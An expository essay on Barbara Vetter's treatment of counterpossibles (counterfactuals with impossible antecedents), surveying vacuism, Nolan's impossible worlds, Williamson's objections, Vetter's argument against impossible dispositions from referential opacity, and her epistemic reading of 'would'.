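# Barbara Vetter on counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, and the logical counterfactuals of decision theory

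## Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents and the dispute over them before 2016

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". A is its antecedent and B its consequent. Usually A is something that did not happen but could have: "If it had not snowed last night, the train would have been on time." A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is metaphysically impossible, which means that it could not have been true in any circumstances. The stock example concerns Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who believed he had squared the circle: constructed, with straightedge and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can do this. Now compare two sentences:

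- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared.

Most people call the "would not have cared" sentence true and the "would have cared" sentence false. The example comes from Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997), where the false sentence was the more extreme claim that everything would have been the case. Later writers on both sides adopted the pair above.

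In *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* (2016), Barbara Vetter holds that whether counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, or counterpossibles, are trivial depends on how "would" is read. On a circumstantial reading, which concerns how things in the world are and could develop, she holds that all counterpossibles are trivial, meaning that they share one truth value whatever the consequent. She holds that some are true and others false on an epistemic reading, which concerns what someone's knowledge or evidence supports.

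Vetter defends dispositionalism, the view that claims about what is possible, necessary or would happen are true because of the dispositions of actual things. A disposition is a property such as the fragility of a glass, with a stimulus (the glass being struck) and a manifestation (its breaking). If some counterpossibles are true and others false, that is a problem for dispositionalism, and Vetter wants to answer it.

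### The standard truth conditions

Most of the debate starts from an account that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B is true in all the A-worlds (the possible worlds where A is true) that are most similar to the actual world, and false otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states this using a function *f*, where *f*(*w*, A) is the set of A-worlds closest to a world *w*. The conditional is true at *w* exactly when *f*(*w*, A) is a subset of the set of B-worlds.

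If a dry match is in an ordinary room, then in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, the room still contains oxygen. So "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true. "If she had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the closest worlds where its antecedent is true have no oxygen in the room. Which worlds count as closest also depends on context. Whether Caesar would have used catapults or nuclear weapons if he had commanded in a modern war depends on whether speakers hold fixed his technology or his ruthlessness.

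Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest A-world (if A is possible at all). Lewis allowed ties, and also doubted that a closest world always exists. *Remarks on counterpossibles* (Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, 2012) illustrates the doubt with an example in which, for any world where I drank more than I actually did, there is a closer one where the extra amount was half as large. Lewis's full rule therefore counts the conditional as true if either no possible world makes A true, or some world where A and B are both true is closer than any world where A is true and B is false.

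Counterpossibles fall under the clause for cases where there is no A-world. No possible world contains a squared circle, so *f*(*w*, A) is the empty set, which is a subset of every set. Both Hobbes sentences are therefore true, as is any other counterfactual with that antecedent. In the same sense, if my office contains no zebras, all the zebras in my office are wearing trousers. Lewis was content with this result. In the survey *Counterpossibles*, Alexander Kocurek quotes Lewis's shrugging response to an impossible supposition, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

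Vacuism is Lewis's view that every counterpossible is trivially true, while non-vacuism is the view that some are true and others false.

One might suspect that vacuism is just a quirk of Lewis's definition. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, a later defence of the view, argues that it is not. Suppose the truth value of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever B is, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. But "if A were the case, A would be the case" is surely true. So all of them are true. The argument is valid, and it tells the non-vacuist exactly what to deny, namely that possible worlds alone settle the matter. Williamson grants that the theoretical pressures towards vacuism are "not obviously irresistible". (Someone who gave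 up the principle about "if A, A" could make all counterpossibles false instead. Vetter's dispositionalism can live with either result, so long as they do not differ among themselves.)

The first objection to vacuism is that the "would have cared" sentence clearly seems false. Brogaard and Salerno add that philosophers constantly draw consequences from theories they take to be impossible. For example, a classical logician accepts that if intuitionistic logic were correct, the law of excluded middle ("either P or not P") would not hold without restriction, and rejects the opposite conditional. Brogaard and Salerno also describe a graduate student who thinks he would have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem if it had been false. His advisor replies that even if he finishes graduate school, it will still be false that he would have refuted the theorem had it been false. But the theorem is a necessary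 truth, so vacuism implies that he would have refuted it had it been false. Together with the advisor's remark, this implies that he will not finish graduate school. The reasoning has clearly gone wrong somewhere, though a vacuist can say the mistake was accepting the advisor's remark. The case relies on the same kind of impression as the Hobbes pair.

Vacuists therefore need to explain the impression away. In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson distinguishes truth from usefulness. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on the vacuist view, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing it, since nobody was in a position to know it before the theorem was proved. Williamson also compares counterpossibles with "Every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but is true in standard logic because there are no golden mountains. We habitually treat "every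 F is G" and "every F is not G" as excluding each other, but they do so only when there are some Fs. On his account, we make the same mistake with "would have cared" and "would not have cared". This explains snap judgements reasonably well, but, as Kocurek points out, it is less good at explaining why philosophers who know that the antecedent is impossible, and have no trouble with empty generalisations, still think on reflection that some counterpossibles are false.

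### Nolan's impossible worlds and what they cost

Nolan proposed keeping the rule about closest worlds and adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* defines an impossible world as a way things could not have been. For every proposition that cannot be true, Nolan posits an impossible world where it is true. Lewis could not accept this, because he took other worlds to be universes as real as ours, and a contradiction true in a real universe would be a true contradiction. Most philosophers take worlds to be abstract representations, such as sets of sentences, and there is nothing especially mysterious about a set that includes "Hobbes squared the circle".

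The two Hobbes counterfactuals now differ in truth value. Hobbes squares the circle in the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true, including that the children cared. He also squares it in a world just like ours apart from a secret construction in his study. The explosion world is about as unlike ours as a world could be, so the second world is closer to ours, and the children in it do not care. Nolan treats mathematics the same way. The axiom of foundation is a standard axiom of set theory that rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves. If it were false, there would be sets of the kind it excludes, but 1 would still not equal 2.

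Evaluating these counterfactuals requires deciding which impossible worlds are close, and Nolan offers judgements rather than a rule. He admits that he would find it hard to prove them to a sceptic. Nobody has a complete rule for possible worlds either, as the Caesar example shows, but possible worlds all obey logic and arithmetic, which limits what can vary between them. Kocurek counts several attempts since Nolan's to define similarity for impossible worlds, "with varying success".

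Nolan did propose one general constraint, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition: any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. He was not sure of it. Suppose experts came to prefer intuitionistic logic, and it led to breakthroughs in many fields that classical logic would have blocked. Someone open-minded might say that intuitionistic logic would then have turned out to be correct. But if classical logic is in fact correct, the closest *possible* worlds of this kind are ones where the experts are mistaken, so the condition implies that intuitionistic logic would not have turned out to be correct. Nolan wondered whether the open-minded answer belonged to "some sort of evidential conditional instead", which is close to what Vetter would later say about non-trivial counterpossibles in general.

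The other drawback is a weaker logic of counterfactuals. On the Lewis–Stalnaker account, if B and C would both be the case, so would anything that follows from them together. Nolan's counterexample supposes that only two things were the case: that a red rose existed and that a red apple existed. Both would then exist, but it would not be the case that some flower was the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third thing. Nolan concludes that almost no distinctive laws of counterfactuals hold for every antecedent. "If A, A" probably still holds, and so does modus ponens, the step from "if A were the case, B would be" and "A" to "B".

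The formal model in Francesco Berto, Rohan French and colleagues' *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017) makes the reason clear. At a possible world, "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. At an impossible world the model assigns a truth value to each sentence directly, so "A and B" can be true there while A is not. To restore the lost inferences, they add the premise that A is possible. If the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition also holds, the closest A-worlds are all possible worlds, and every inference the standard account allows is valid again. Ordinary counterfactuals then keep their usual logic, but this depends on the condition, which Nolan himself doubted.

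### Williamson's two arguments and the replies

Williamson's 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* gave vacuism its best-known defence before Vetter wrote. One of its arguments uses two names for the planet Venus, "Hesperus" (the evening star) and "Phosphorus" (the morning star). Since Hesperus is Phosphorus, and a thing could not have been distinct from itself, "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is impossible. A non-vacuist will want to accept "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus", which repeats its antecedent, and to reject "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus". Yet the two sentences differ only in which name for Venus comes first in the consequent.

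In ordinary counterfactuals, such a swap doesn't change the truth value. If it is true that a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it is also true that it would have hit Phosphorus. According to Williamson, this is because both sentences are about the same objects, properties and relations. Swapping names can change the truth value of a belief report, because belief depends on how the believer represents the thing. But Williamson holds that counterfactuals are not about representations, and that a theory on which the swap changes their truth value must therefore be wrong.

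According to Kocurek, Brogaard and Salerno reply by restricting the principle that names can be swapped to counterfactuals with possible antecedents, which include the one about the rocket. Williamson later called the result an "implausibly hybrid semantics", in which counterfactuals behave differently depending on whether their antecedents are possible. Berto and colleagues argue that we should expect the principle to fail for impossible antecedents. They reason that if the morning star had not been the evening star, modern astronomy would have been badly wrong, whereas if the morning star had not been the morning star, the error would have been in modern logic. In their model, a world where Hesperus and Phosphorus are distinct need not be one where Phosphorus is distinct from itself.

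They also deny that sensitivity of this kind has to come from representation. They compare it to grounding, the relation in which one fact holds because another does. Philosophers who discuss grounding already distinguish between claims that are true in all the same possible worlds. I find the comparison only partly helpful to them, since the familiar grounding cases involve necessarily equivalent sentences, not two names for one thing. Kocurek puts the reply better when he says that the truth value of a sentence can be *sensitive* to the names in it even though the sentence is *about* a planet. This still leaves unexplained why a conditional about a planet should be sensitive to its names at all, and on this point Vetter sides with Williamson as far as the circumstantial reading is concerned.

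Williamson also argues that counterpossibles that seem false stop seeming so when we think them through. Suppose I wrote "11" as the answer to "5 + 7" in a quiz. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer" sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then, subtracting one from each side, 5 + 6 would be 12. After eleven more steps, 0 would be 1. So if I gave 0 right answers, I gave 1 right answer, and the sentence is true after all.

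Non-vacuists reject the steps because each subtraction relies on ordinary arithmetic, and the supposition was that arithmetic is different. The closest world where 5 + 7 is 13 need not be one where 5 + 6 is 12. But mathematicians successfully reason in this way. In proving that there is no largest prime, one may say, "If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would have a prime factor larger than *p*." That is a counterpossible, and everyone accepts it because ordinary arithmetic carries over into the supposition. Williamson pressed the point in later work. Berto and colleagues answer, in Kocurek's account, that people doing a proof hold the mathematical facts fixed, while people talking about my quiz need not. That is plausible, but it needs independent evidence, and an explanation of why the sentence about primes is so hard to hear as false even outside a proof. Vacuists, in turn, must explain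 why that sentence belongs in the proof and its opposite does not, since on their view the two are equally true.

The arithmetical argument is also limited because it relies on calculation, and many counterpossibles contain nothing to calculate. For example, chemistry, not logic or arithmetic, showed that the antecedent of "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" is false, and no series of small steps leads from that antecedent to an arbitrary conclusion.

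## Vetter's argument that there are no impossible dispositions

Dispositionalists have their own reason to hope that counterpossibles never differ in truth value. If one of the Hobbes sentences is true and the other false, their explanation of what is possible conflicts with their explanation of what would happen. Vetter sets out this conflict using simplified truth conditions. She then argues that it never arises, because nothing has an impossible disposition (one whose stimulus or manifestation is metaphysically impossible).

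### Truth conditions based on dispositions

A vase can break because it is fragile. The general rule is:

- (POSS) "Possibly p" is true if and only if something has a disposition whose manifestation consists in p.

"Necessarily p" then means that not-p is impossible.

Counterfactuals are harder to account for. If a glass is disposed to break when struck, then, other things being equal, it would break if struck. But a glass packed in styrofoam would not break if struck, although it is still fragile. Vetter's solution is to consider the larger system of glass and styrofoam, which has no disposition (or too weak a one) for the glass to break when struck. Which systems are relevant depends on the context, and there may be several, such as the glass with its packing, or those two and the person handling them.

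- (COUNT) "If p were the case, q would be the case" is true if and only if every contextually relevant system has a disposition with p as its stimulus and q as its manifestation.

This may be too strict. Suppose the relevant systems are a fragile glass, a stone floor and a bar of chocolate. The glass would break if someone dropped it on the floor, but it seems wrong to say that the chocolate has a disposition concerning the glass's fall. So there is a weaker version, which ignores systems with no disposition that has the right stimulus:

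- (COUNT*) "If p were the case, q would be the case" is true if and only if every contextually relevant system that has any disposition with p as its stimulus has one with p as its stimulus and q as its manifestation.

Vetter does not choose between them, and thinks that her argument would also work for other rules with a similar structure.

Let p be "Hobbes squares the circle", and suppose that nothing has a disposition with p as its stimulus. (COUNT) requires every relevant system to have such a disposition. Vetter assumes that there is always at least one relevant system, so the counterfactual is false whatever q is. (COUNT*) requires something only of systems that have such a disposition. There are none, so no system can fail the requirement, and the counterfactual is true whatever q is.

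Let D(s, p, q) mean that system s has a disposition with stimulus p and manifestation q, where s ranges over the relevant systems. (COUNT) requires ∀s D(s, p, q), while (COUNT*) requires ∀s (∃r D(s, p, r) → D(s, p, q)). If D(s, p, r) is false for every s and r, then for every q the formula for (COUNT) is false and the formula for (COUNT*) is true. (COUNT) makes even "If Hobbes had squared the circle, Hobbes would have squared the circle" false. Many people will find this hard to accept, though Vetter can allow it.

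### Why non-trivial counterpossibles are a threat

It follows that if two counterpossibles with the same antecedent differ in truth value, something has a disposition with an impossible stimulus. This alone doesn't contradict (POSS), which is about manifestations, but Vetter says that if stimuli can be impossible, nothing guarantees that manifestations are possible. A more rigorous argument uses the principle "if A were the case, A would be the case", which Nolan is also inclined to keep. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, Hobbes would have squared the circle" is non-trivially true only if some system has a disposition whose manifestation is Hobbes squaring the circle. If some system does, (POSS) implies that Hobbes could have squared the circle, which is false.

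Possible-worlds theorists seem to have the same problem. Once Nolan adds impossible worlds, "possibly p" can no longer mean that p is true in some world. The obvious fix is to say it means that p is true in some *possible* world. One can then leave "possible" unexplained, as Stalnaker does, or look for a separate test of which worlds are possible, as Ross Cameron and Theodore Sider do. Either way, worlds alone no longer explain what possibility is. According to Vetter, possible-worlds theorists can accept this because they have many other uses for worlds, including models of modal logic and theories of belief and meaning.

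Dispositions have not proved useful in those areas. People accept dispositionalism because they find it an attractive account of what possibility is. If they amended (POSS) to say that p is possible when something has a disposition *of the possible kind* for p, they would give up the account that attracted them.

### Jenkins and Nolan's examples

The threat can also come from dispositions directly, without any argument about counterfactuals. A disposition need not ever manifest, since a fragile glass may never break. Jenkins and Nolan (2012), in *Disposition Impossible*, argue that some dispositions could not manifest, and that we rely on such dispositions when we predict and explain the behaviour of people and other things. (This is the same Nolan who proposed impossible worlds.) Their examples include the following:

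- Jane is disposed to be surprised if there is a round square in front of her that she can detect.
- Heidi, a mathematician, is disposed to produce a proof of conjecture X if there is one. X is necessarily false, but nobody has refuted it yet.
- A computer is disposed to display a certain mathematical result if it is true, although it could not be true.
- A population of rabbits is disposed to grow by 0.1 of a rabbit in a given period.

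Vetter thinks that dispositionalists can deal with some of these examples. Jane's disposition may be a disposition to react to the *belief* that there is a round square in front of her, and people can have that belief. The rabbits are a scientific idealisation, and whatever explains other idealisations should explain them too. Jenkins and Nolan also describe mechanisms that are disposed to behave in certain ways under different laws of nature. Vetter sets these cases aside because only metaphysical impossibility matters here.

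Heidi's case is harder. Believing that X is true does not dispose her to prove it, because nobody can prove something false. The computer's case is similar, because it is supposed to respond to the truth of the result and has no belief to respond to instead.

Jenkins and Nolan rely heavily on how natural it sounds to say that Heidi is disposed in this way. Vetter gives this little weight because "disposed" and "disposition" are technical terms in philosophy, so speakers' intuitions about them are a poor guide. "Fragile" and "soluble", by contrast, are ordinary words for the properties that philosophers want to understand. She admits that this point is less decisive here than in the earlier article where she first made it. It might explain away an intuition that we already had reason to reject, but it doesn't provide that reason.

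### The argument from referential opacity

Vetter offers a general one:

- Premise 1. If there are any impossible dispositions, they give rise to referential opacity.
- Premise 2. No disposition gives rise to referential opacity.
- Conclusion. There are no impossible dispositions.

Vetter uses "referential opacity" to mean only that a sentence can change its truth value when one name replaces another name of the same thing. A disposition *gives rise* to opacity if its standard description, "x is disposed to M if S", is opaque although the descriptions of M and S are not opaque by themselves. This excludes a disposition to react to the belief that Hesperus is bright, whose description is opaque only because "belief" is already opaque.

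The case for Premise 1 is an example. Hari is an excellent astronomer who specialises in our planetary system and has neither interest in nor talent for debates about non-classical logic. Compare:

- Hari is disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus.
- Hari is disposed to make a great discovery if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus.

If Heidi is disposed to prove X if there is a proof, then by the same reasoning Hari is disposed to find out that Hesperus is distinct from Phosphorus, if it is. That would be a great discovery, so someone who believes in impossible dispositions should accept this sentence about Hari. But if Phosphorus were distinct from itself, that would be a matter for logicians, and Hari would miss it. So the same sentence with "Phosphorus" in place of "Hesperus" should be false. The two sentences differ only in one name for Venus, like the pair of counterfactuals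 that Williamson used against non-vacuism.

The wording of the example matters because "find out that Hesperus is not Phosphorus" would be opaque by itself. Finding out, like believing, depends on how one thinks of a thing. But "make a great discovery" contains no names, and "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is false whichever name comes first. If the pair is opaque, the opacity seems to come from "is disposed to".

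Vetter defends Premise 2 by arguing that dispositions do not depend on language or on what anyone knows, except for dispositions to respond to words or to states of mind. Suppose a key called Kay opens a door that has two names, "Dora" and "Doris". Kay's disposition to open the door is extrinsic, meaning that it depends on something other than Kay, so changing the door's lock would remove it. But it depends on the door itself, which is the same whichever name we use. The disposition ascribed to Hari is supposed to concern Venus, so it should not matter which name we use for Venus.

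One might object that Hari's case is one of the exceptions. Making a discovery means coming to know something that nobody knew before, so perhaps the difference between the two sentences comes from Hari's thinking and not from dispositions in general. Heidi proves things and the computer processes representations, so the examples that Vetter finds hardest to explain away all involve something that represents the world. I think Premise 2 would be more secure with an example in which nothing represents the world. Still, anyone who makes this objection has to explain how Hari's way of thinking about Venus can be part of a disposition whose stimulus is supposed to be a fact about Venus itself.

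### Four objections

Vetter considers four objections. One is that agents' dispositions are sensitive to names. Suppose I love *Middlemarch* but know its author only as George Eliot, not as Marian Evans. I may seem disposed to read a novel by George Eliot if someone gives me one, but not a novel by Marian Evans. A mountaineer called Reinhold may likewise seem disposed to climb Mount Everest if he tries, but not to climb Sagarmatha, which is the same mountain. Vetter answers that I am disposed to read novels with "George Eliot" on the cover, which is a disposition involving a name. Trying to climb Everest and trying to climb Sagarmatha are the same thing, and Reinhold is disposed to succeed at it. If "trying" means saying to himself "I shall climb Sagarmatha", the name is already part of the stimulus.

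Another objection is that Kay might have conflicting dispositions towards Dora and towards Doris, and the fact that they are one door only stops Kay from manifesting both. Packing around a fragile glass similarly stops it from breaking but leaves it fragile. But the packing is external to the glass's disposition, whereas the door is part of what Kay's disposition is, so a disposition that involves Dora involves Doris.

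An opponent could also deny that any disposition involves a particular object, because descriptions of purely general dispositions contain no names to swap. Vetter finds the key a perfectly intuitive counterexample, and cites Jennifer McKitrick's work on extrinsic dispositions in support. Dispositions like the key's may not be fundamental, but Heidi's and Jane's dispositions are not fundamental either.

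The last objection accepts the argument about names but holds that it doesn't cover a disposition such as seeing a round square if there is one, since "a round square" is not a name. Vetter replies that this restriction is ad hoc. The intuitions in favour of impossible dispositions are just as strong in the cases with names, and if they are wrong there, we have no reason to trust them elsewhere.

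Vetter's argument depends heavily on this reply. If Premise 1 means that *every* impossible disposition gives rise to opacity, it is false, because a description without names cannot be opaque in Vetter's sense. If it means that *some* would do so if there were any, the argument rules out every impossible disposition, but an opponent can reject the premise by accepting only the cases without names. The reply removes a reason to believe in those cases but does not show that they are impossible.

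I find Vetter's argument fairly convincing as far as intuitions go. The reasoning about Hari copies the reasoning about Heidi, so anyone who gives up Hari's disposition needs to say why Heidi's is better. The restriction may also exclude more than it seems to. Vetter suspects that conjecture X, written out in full, would involve mathematical objects, and numerals name numbers. But the round-square example is harder to dismiss than Jane's surprise, because one can believe that there is a round square when there is none, but can see one only if it is there. And if Jenkins and Nolan are right that impossible dispositions help us predict and explain things, we have a reason to accept them that doesn't depend on how the descriptions sound.

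### The answer in *Potentiality* and later criticism

Vetter had already given a different answer in her 2015 book *Potentiality*. Philosophers usually say that a stimulus and a manifestation together determine which disposition a thing has. In the book, Vetter says the manifestation alone determines it, so a thing is fragile if it can break easily. According to Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Potentiality Chapter 2 (Vetter)*, a reading-group handout, one reason is that no single stimulus fits. A specific stimulus leaves out fragile objects that break in other ways, while fragile objects sometimes undergo a more general one without breaking. No threshold of force seems to pick out all and only the fragile objects either. Vetter uses "potentiality" for the broader kind of property, which a thing can have to any degree. The Golden Gate Bridge has some potentiality to break, but not enough for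 us to call it fragile.

On this view, a disposition has no separate stimulus, so it cannot have an impossible one. The question about Heidi is whether she can prove X, and she cannot, because X is false. Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Chapter 7*, a handout on the chapter that gives this answer, reports that the mechanical cases are treated the same way. It also reports that the claim of growth by 0.1 of a rabbit is not literally true, so neither is the claim about the rabbits' disposition. Vetter deliberately does not rely on this view of dispositions in the 2016 paper, so the argument from opacity should also appeal to dispositionalists who think dispositions have stimuli.

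Some dispositions, such as a disposition to sing when it rains, seem to need a stimulus. In *Replies*, a response to critics of the book, Vetter makes the stimulus part of the manifestation, so that this disposition becomes a potentiality to be caused by rain to sing. Jane's disposition would likewise be a potentiality to be caused by a round square to feel surprise. A round square cannot cause anyone to do anything, so Jane has no such potentiality. Jenkins and Nolan could reply that this assumes a thing must be able to manifest its dispositions, which they deny.

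A plain conditional would not work as the manifestation. Since there is no proof, a sleeping Heidi and a stone both "produce a proof if there is one". Ralf Busse made a similar criticism of Vetter's earlier account of dispositions in physics, and she accepts it. He argued that if the manifestation is a conditional, a thing could have the disposition merely by being disposed not to meet the condition.

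In *Potential problems?*, Wildman doubts that manifestations are enough to tell dispositions apart. Fear of clowns and fear of dogs both seem to manifest as fear, although Vetter can distinguish them by including the clowns or the dogs in the manifestation. "Perishable" and "destructible" are harder to distinguish, since both manifest as going out of existence, yet we usually apply "perishable" to things that are or were alive and "destructible" to artefacts. Vetter suspects that the difference is in the meanings of the words, not in the properties. Wildman's criticism affects the answer in *Potentiality*, but not the argument from opacity.

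Wildman also argues that mortality is a potentiality that its owner cannot manifest. If dying means ceasing to exist, and only things that exist have properties, I can never have the property that would manifest my mortality. My death, unlike Heidi's proof, is obviously possible, so this is not the kind of counterexample to (POSS) that Jenkins and Nolan want. But it casts doubt on the idea that my death is possible because I can manifest a property. Vetter could avoid the problem by holding that things never stop existing altogether, even when they die, and she thinks she is committed to such a view anyway.

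The 2015 answer also makes (COUNT) and (COUNT*) harder to use, since both mention stimuli. In *Barbara Vetter's Potentiality Account of Counterfactuals*, Casini (2022) tries to build a full account of counterfactuals from the brief proposal in the book. She runs into difficulties, some of which she thinks could also damage Vetter's theory of possibility, but she recommends developing the theory further rather than abandoning it.

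Giannini and Tugby (2020), in *Potentiality*, agree with Vetter about the rabbits. They also reject the idea that masses have an impossible disposition to attract each other by an inverse cube law, because masses would then need infinitely many such dispositions, one for each possible formula. But they think that scientists' claims about what would happen on a frictionless plane can be substantively true or false, even if nothing actual could produce such a plane. To explain this, they propose that some properties exist even though nothing has them. Their view also makes the examples about laws of nature harder to set aside. As Metaphysics of Entanglement notes, Vetter could hold that the laws are metaphysically necessary, which would make breaking them metaphysically impossible.

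A later problem for (POSS) comes from Vetter herself. Vetter and Busse, in *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, consider ordinary dispositions that something prevents from ever manifesting. A *mask* is a condition that prevents a disposition from manifesting, like bubble wrap around a vase. Normally the vase could still break without the wrap. But suppose that a mask always works and could not have been absent. For example, suppose that a perfectly good and all-powerful God exists necessarily and makes the world take the best possible course, and that Ann's singing would take it off that course. Ann is able to sing, but the following claims lead to a contradiction:

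1. Ann has a potentiality to sing. So it is possible that Ann sings.
2. Nothing has a potentiality for Ann to sing while this God exists. So it is necessary that she does not sing while God exists.
3. Nothing has a potentiality for this God not to exist. So it is necessary that God exists.

Together, 2 and 3 imply that Ann necessarily does not sing, which contradicts 1. In the full version, "potentiality" includes *iterated* potentialities, such as the potentiality to acquire a potentiality, since someone who cannot speak Finnish may still be able to learn it. An atheist can reject the example, but Vetter and Busse give another that uses determinism, with necessary laws of nature and a necessary first state of the universe in place of God. They think denying the examples one by one is not enough, because nothing in dispositionalism rules out such masks in general.

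Vetter and Busse consider adding to the definition of possibility that no such mask exists, or saying that a necessary mask removes the potentiality. Either change makes what is possible for Ann depend on the rest of the world, although much of the appeal of dispositionalism is that it locates possibilities in individual things. A dispositionalist could instead say that Ann's ability to sing guarantees that no such mask exists, but then one person's talent would restrict the laws or the beginning of the universe. They do not solve the problem. The argument from opacity does not help either, because singing is not an impossible manifestation in the way that proving a false conjecture is, and "Ann is disposed to sing" stays true whichever of her names we use.

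## Vetter's epistemic reading of non-trivial counterpossibles, and the replies to it

If nothing has an impossible disposition, Vetter's two rules for counterfactuals, (COUNT) and (COUNT*), give all counterpossibles the same truth value. Yet one of the Hobbes sentences seems true and the other false. Vetter explains this impression by saying that "would" has more than one reading, and that people who find some counterpossibles true and others false are using one that a theory of dispositions doesn't cover. She calls this strategy "divide and conquer".

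### Two readings of "would"

Words like "may" and "can" have several readings. "Paula may come later" can mean that Paula has permission to come later or, on the epistemic reading, that she will come later for all the speaker knows. "Paula can play the violin" usually has a circumstantial reading, since it is about Paula's abilities and perhaps whether she has a violin to hand.

Philosophers usually give counterfactuals a circumstantial reading too. They often support this with a pair of sentences from Ernest Adams:

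- If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

We accept the sentence with "did" because we know that somebody shot Kennedy. The sentence with "would have" needs more than that, such as a second gunman who was ready to shoot.

But Vetter uses examples from Dorothy Edgington to show that "would" can also be about evidence. The organiser of a treasure hunt tells a contestant that the treasure is in the attic or the garden. She sends her partner to the garden, searches the attic herself, and finds the treasure there. When he asks why she sent him to the garden, she answers that if the treasure hadn't been in the attic, it would have been in the garden. This sounds right even if the organiser never thought of hiding anything in the garden. The contestant means that her evidence, together with the assumption that the treasure wasn't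 in the attic, pointed to the garden.

In another of Edgington's examples, which comes from Bas van Fraassen, a conjuror claims to have taken a penny from a boy's pocket. The boy objects that if the penny had come from there, it would have been silver. His reason is that all the coins in his pocket are silver, not that the pocket turns pennies into silver.

On the circumstantial reading of the treasure hunter's answer, the relevant possible worlds are as similar as possible to ours until someone hides the treasure somewhere other than the attic. On the epistemic reading, they are the worlds that best fit her evidence, except that the treasure is not in the attic.

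Vetter also cites a corpus study by Peter Collins, who classified 64.3% of uses of "hypothetical *would*" as epistemic and only 22.9% as circumstantial. This suggests that the epistemic reading is common, but the figures cover hypothetical "would" in general, so they don't show how people read a sentence about squaring the circle.

Williamson grants that some conditionals of this kind "arguably have an epistemic reading", and warns that it can be hard to tell which reading one is using. He mostly sets epistemic readings aside, though he thinks some of his conclusions may extend to them. Daniel Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, reports that Williamson later came to doubt that there is a separate epistemic reading. On Williamson's later proposal, context can restrict the relevant possible worlds to those that might be actual for all the speaker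 knows. Restricting the possible worlds cannot add one where Hobbes squares the circle, so all counterpossibles would still be trivially true. Vetter therefore needs "would" to be sometimes about evidence, and that evidence to leave open, or have once left open, metaphysically impossible scenarios.

Kocurek (2020), in *On the Substitution of Identicals in Counterfactual Reasoning*, raises a different doubt. He thinks the contestant's answer no longer sounds correct once we learn that the person who hid the treasure didn't know there was a garden. He also notes that we apparently cannot accept a counterfactual on one reading while denying it on the other, which we should be able to do if there were two separate readings. He suggests that context determines what we hold fixed, as in the example of Caesar's weapons. Vetter could accept much of this. She is willing to call "would" ambiguous,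 but her strategy only requires a difference between epistemic and circumstantial uses, and context might produce that difference.

### From names to evidence

Vetter then argues that dispositionalists need to account only for circumstantial readings, since a glass's dispositions don't depend on what anyone knows. If dispositions explain epistemic claims at all, they are probably the speaker's dispositions.

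Vetter adds that linguists have independent reasons to separate the two kinds of modality. Epistemic modals seem to apply to a whole sentence, including its tense. "Paula might have left" can mean that, given our present evidence, it is possible that she left earlier. Circumstantial modals seem to go with the predicate, as when "Paula can swim" ascribes an ability to Paula. This difference doesn't help much in classifying uses of "would", because, as Kocurek notes, Vetter acknowledges in another 2016 paper that counterfactuals can apply to whole tensed sentences, as epistemic modals do. Her test for "would" is instead referential opacity, which she also used against impossible dispositions.

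She first shows that epistemic modals can be opaque, using an example from Beau Madison Mount. Ortcutt runs a criminal enterprise on the East Coast under his own name and another on the West Coast under the name "Lingens". A police officer has a few clues that suggest Ortcutt and Lingens are the same man. Her partner tells her not to get carried away, because "Ortcutt might not be Lingens". Given what they know, this seems true, but "Ortcutt might not be Ortcutt" would be false. The officers don't know that both names refer to one man, so replacing one name with the other can change whether the sentence is true.

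Vetter then claims that opacity is conclusive evidence of an epistemic reading when the choice is between epistemic and circumstantial. She accepts Williamson's point that counterfactuals are not about how we represent things, but only for circumstantial ones. Her reasoning is as follows:

1. If some counterpossibles are true and others false, they are opaque, as in the pair about Hesperus and Phosphorus.
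2. Circumstantial counterfactuals are never opaque.
3. So counterpossibles that are non-trivially true or false are not circumstantial, and must be epistemic.

All counterpossibles, then, are trivial on the circumstantial reading, but some may be true and others false on the epistemic reading. Vetter says that an account like Nolan's, which uses impossible worlds, may well be right about the epistemic reading.

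This strategy is available to anyone who thinks counterpossibles are trivial, which is why the paper's title says "not only" for dispositionalists. A follower of Lewis could keep Lewis's truth conditions for circumstantial counterfactuals and use impossible worlds only for epistemic ones. In a survey, Kocurek calls Vetter's position "epistemic nonvacuism" and points out an advantage of it. Non-vacuists usually find it hard to explain how we know what would happen in impossible circumstances, but there is less to explain if non-trivial counterpossibles are about our own evidence.

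However, the test does not directly apply to the example that started the debate. If we replace "Hobbes" with another name for the same man, neither Hobbes sentence changes its truth value. Vetter needs to assume that whatever makes the Hobbes pair non-trivial also makes the Hesperus pair opaque.

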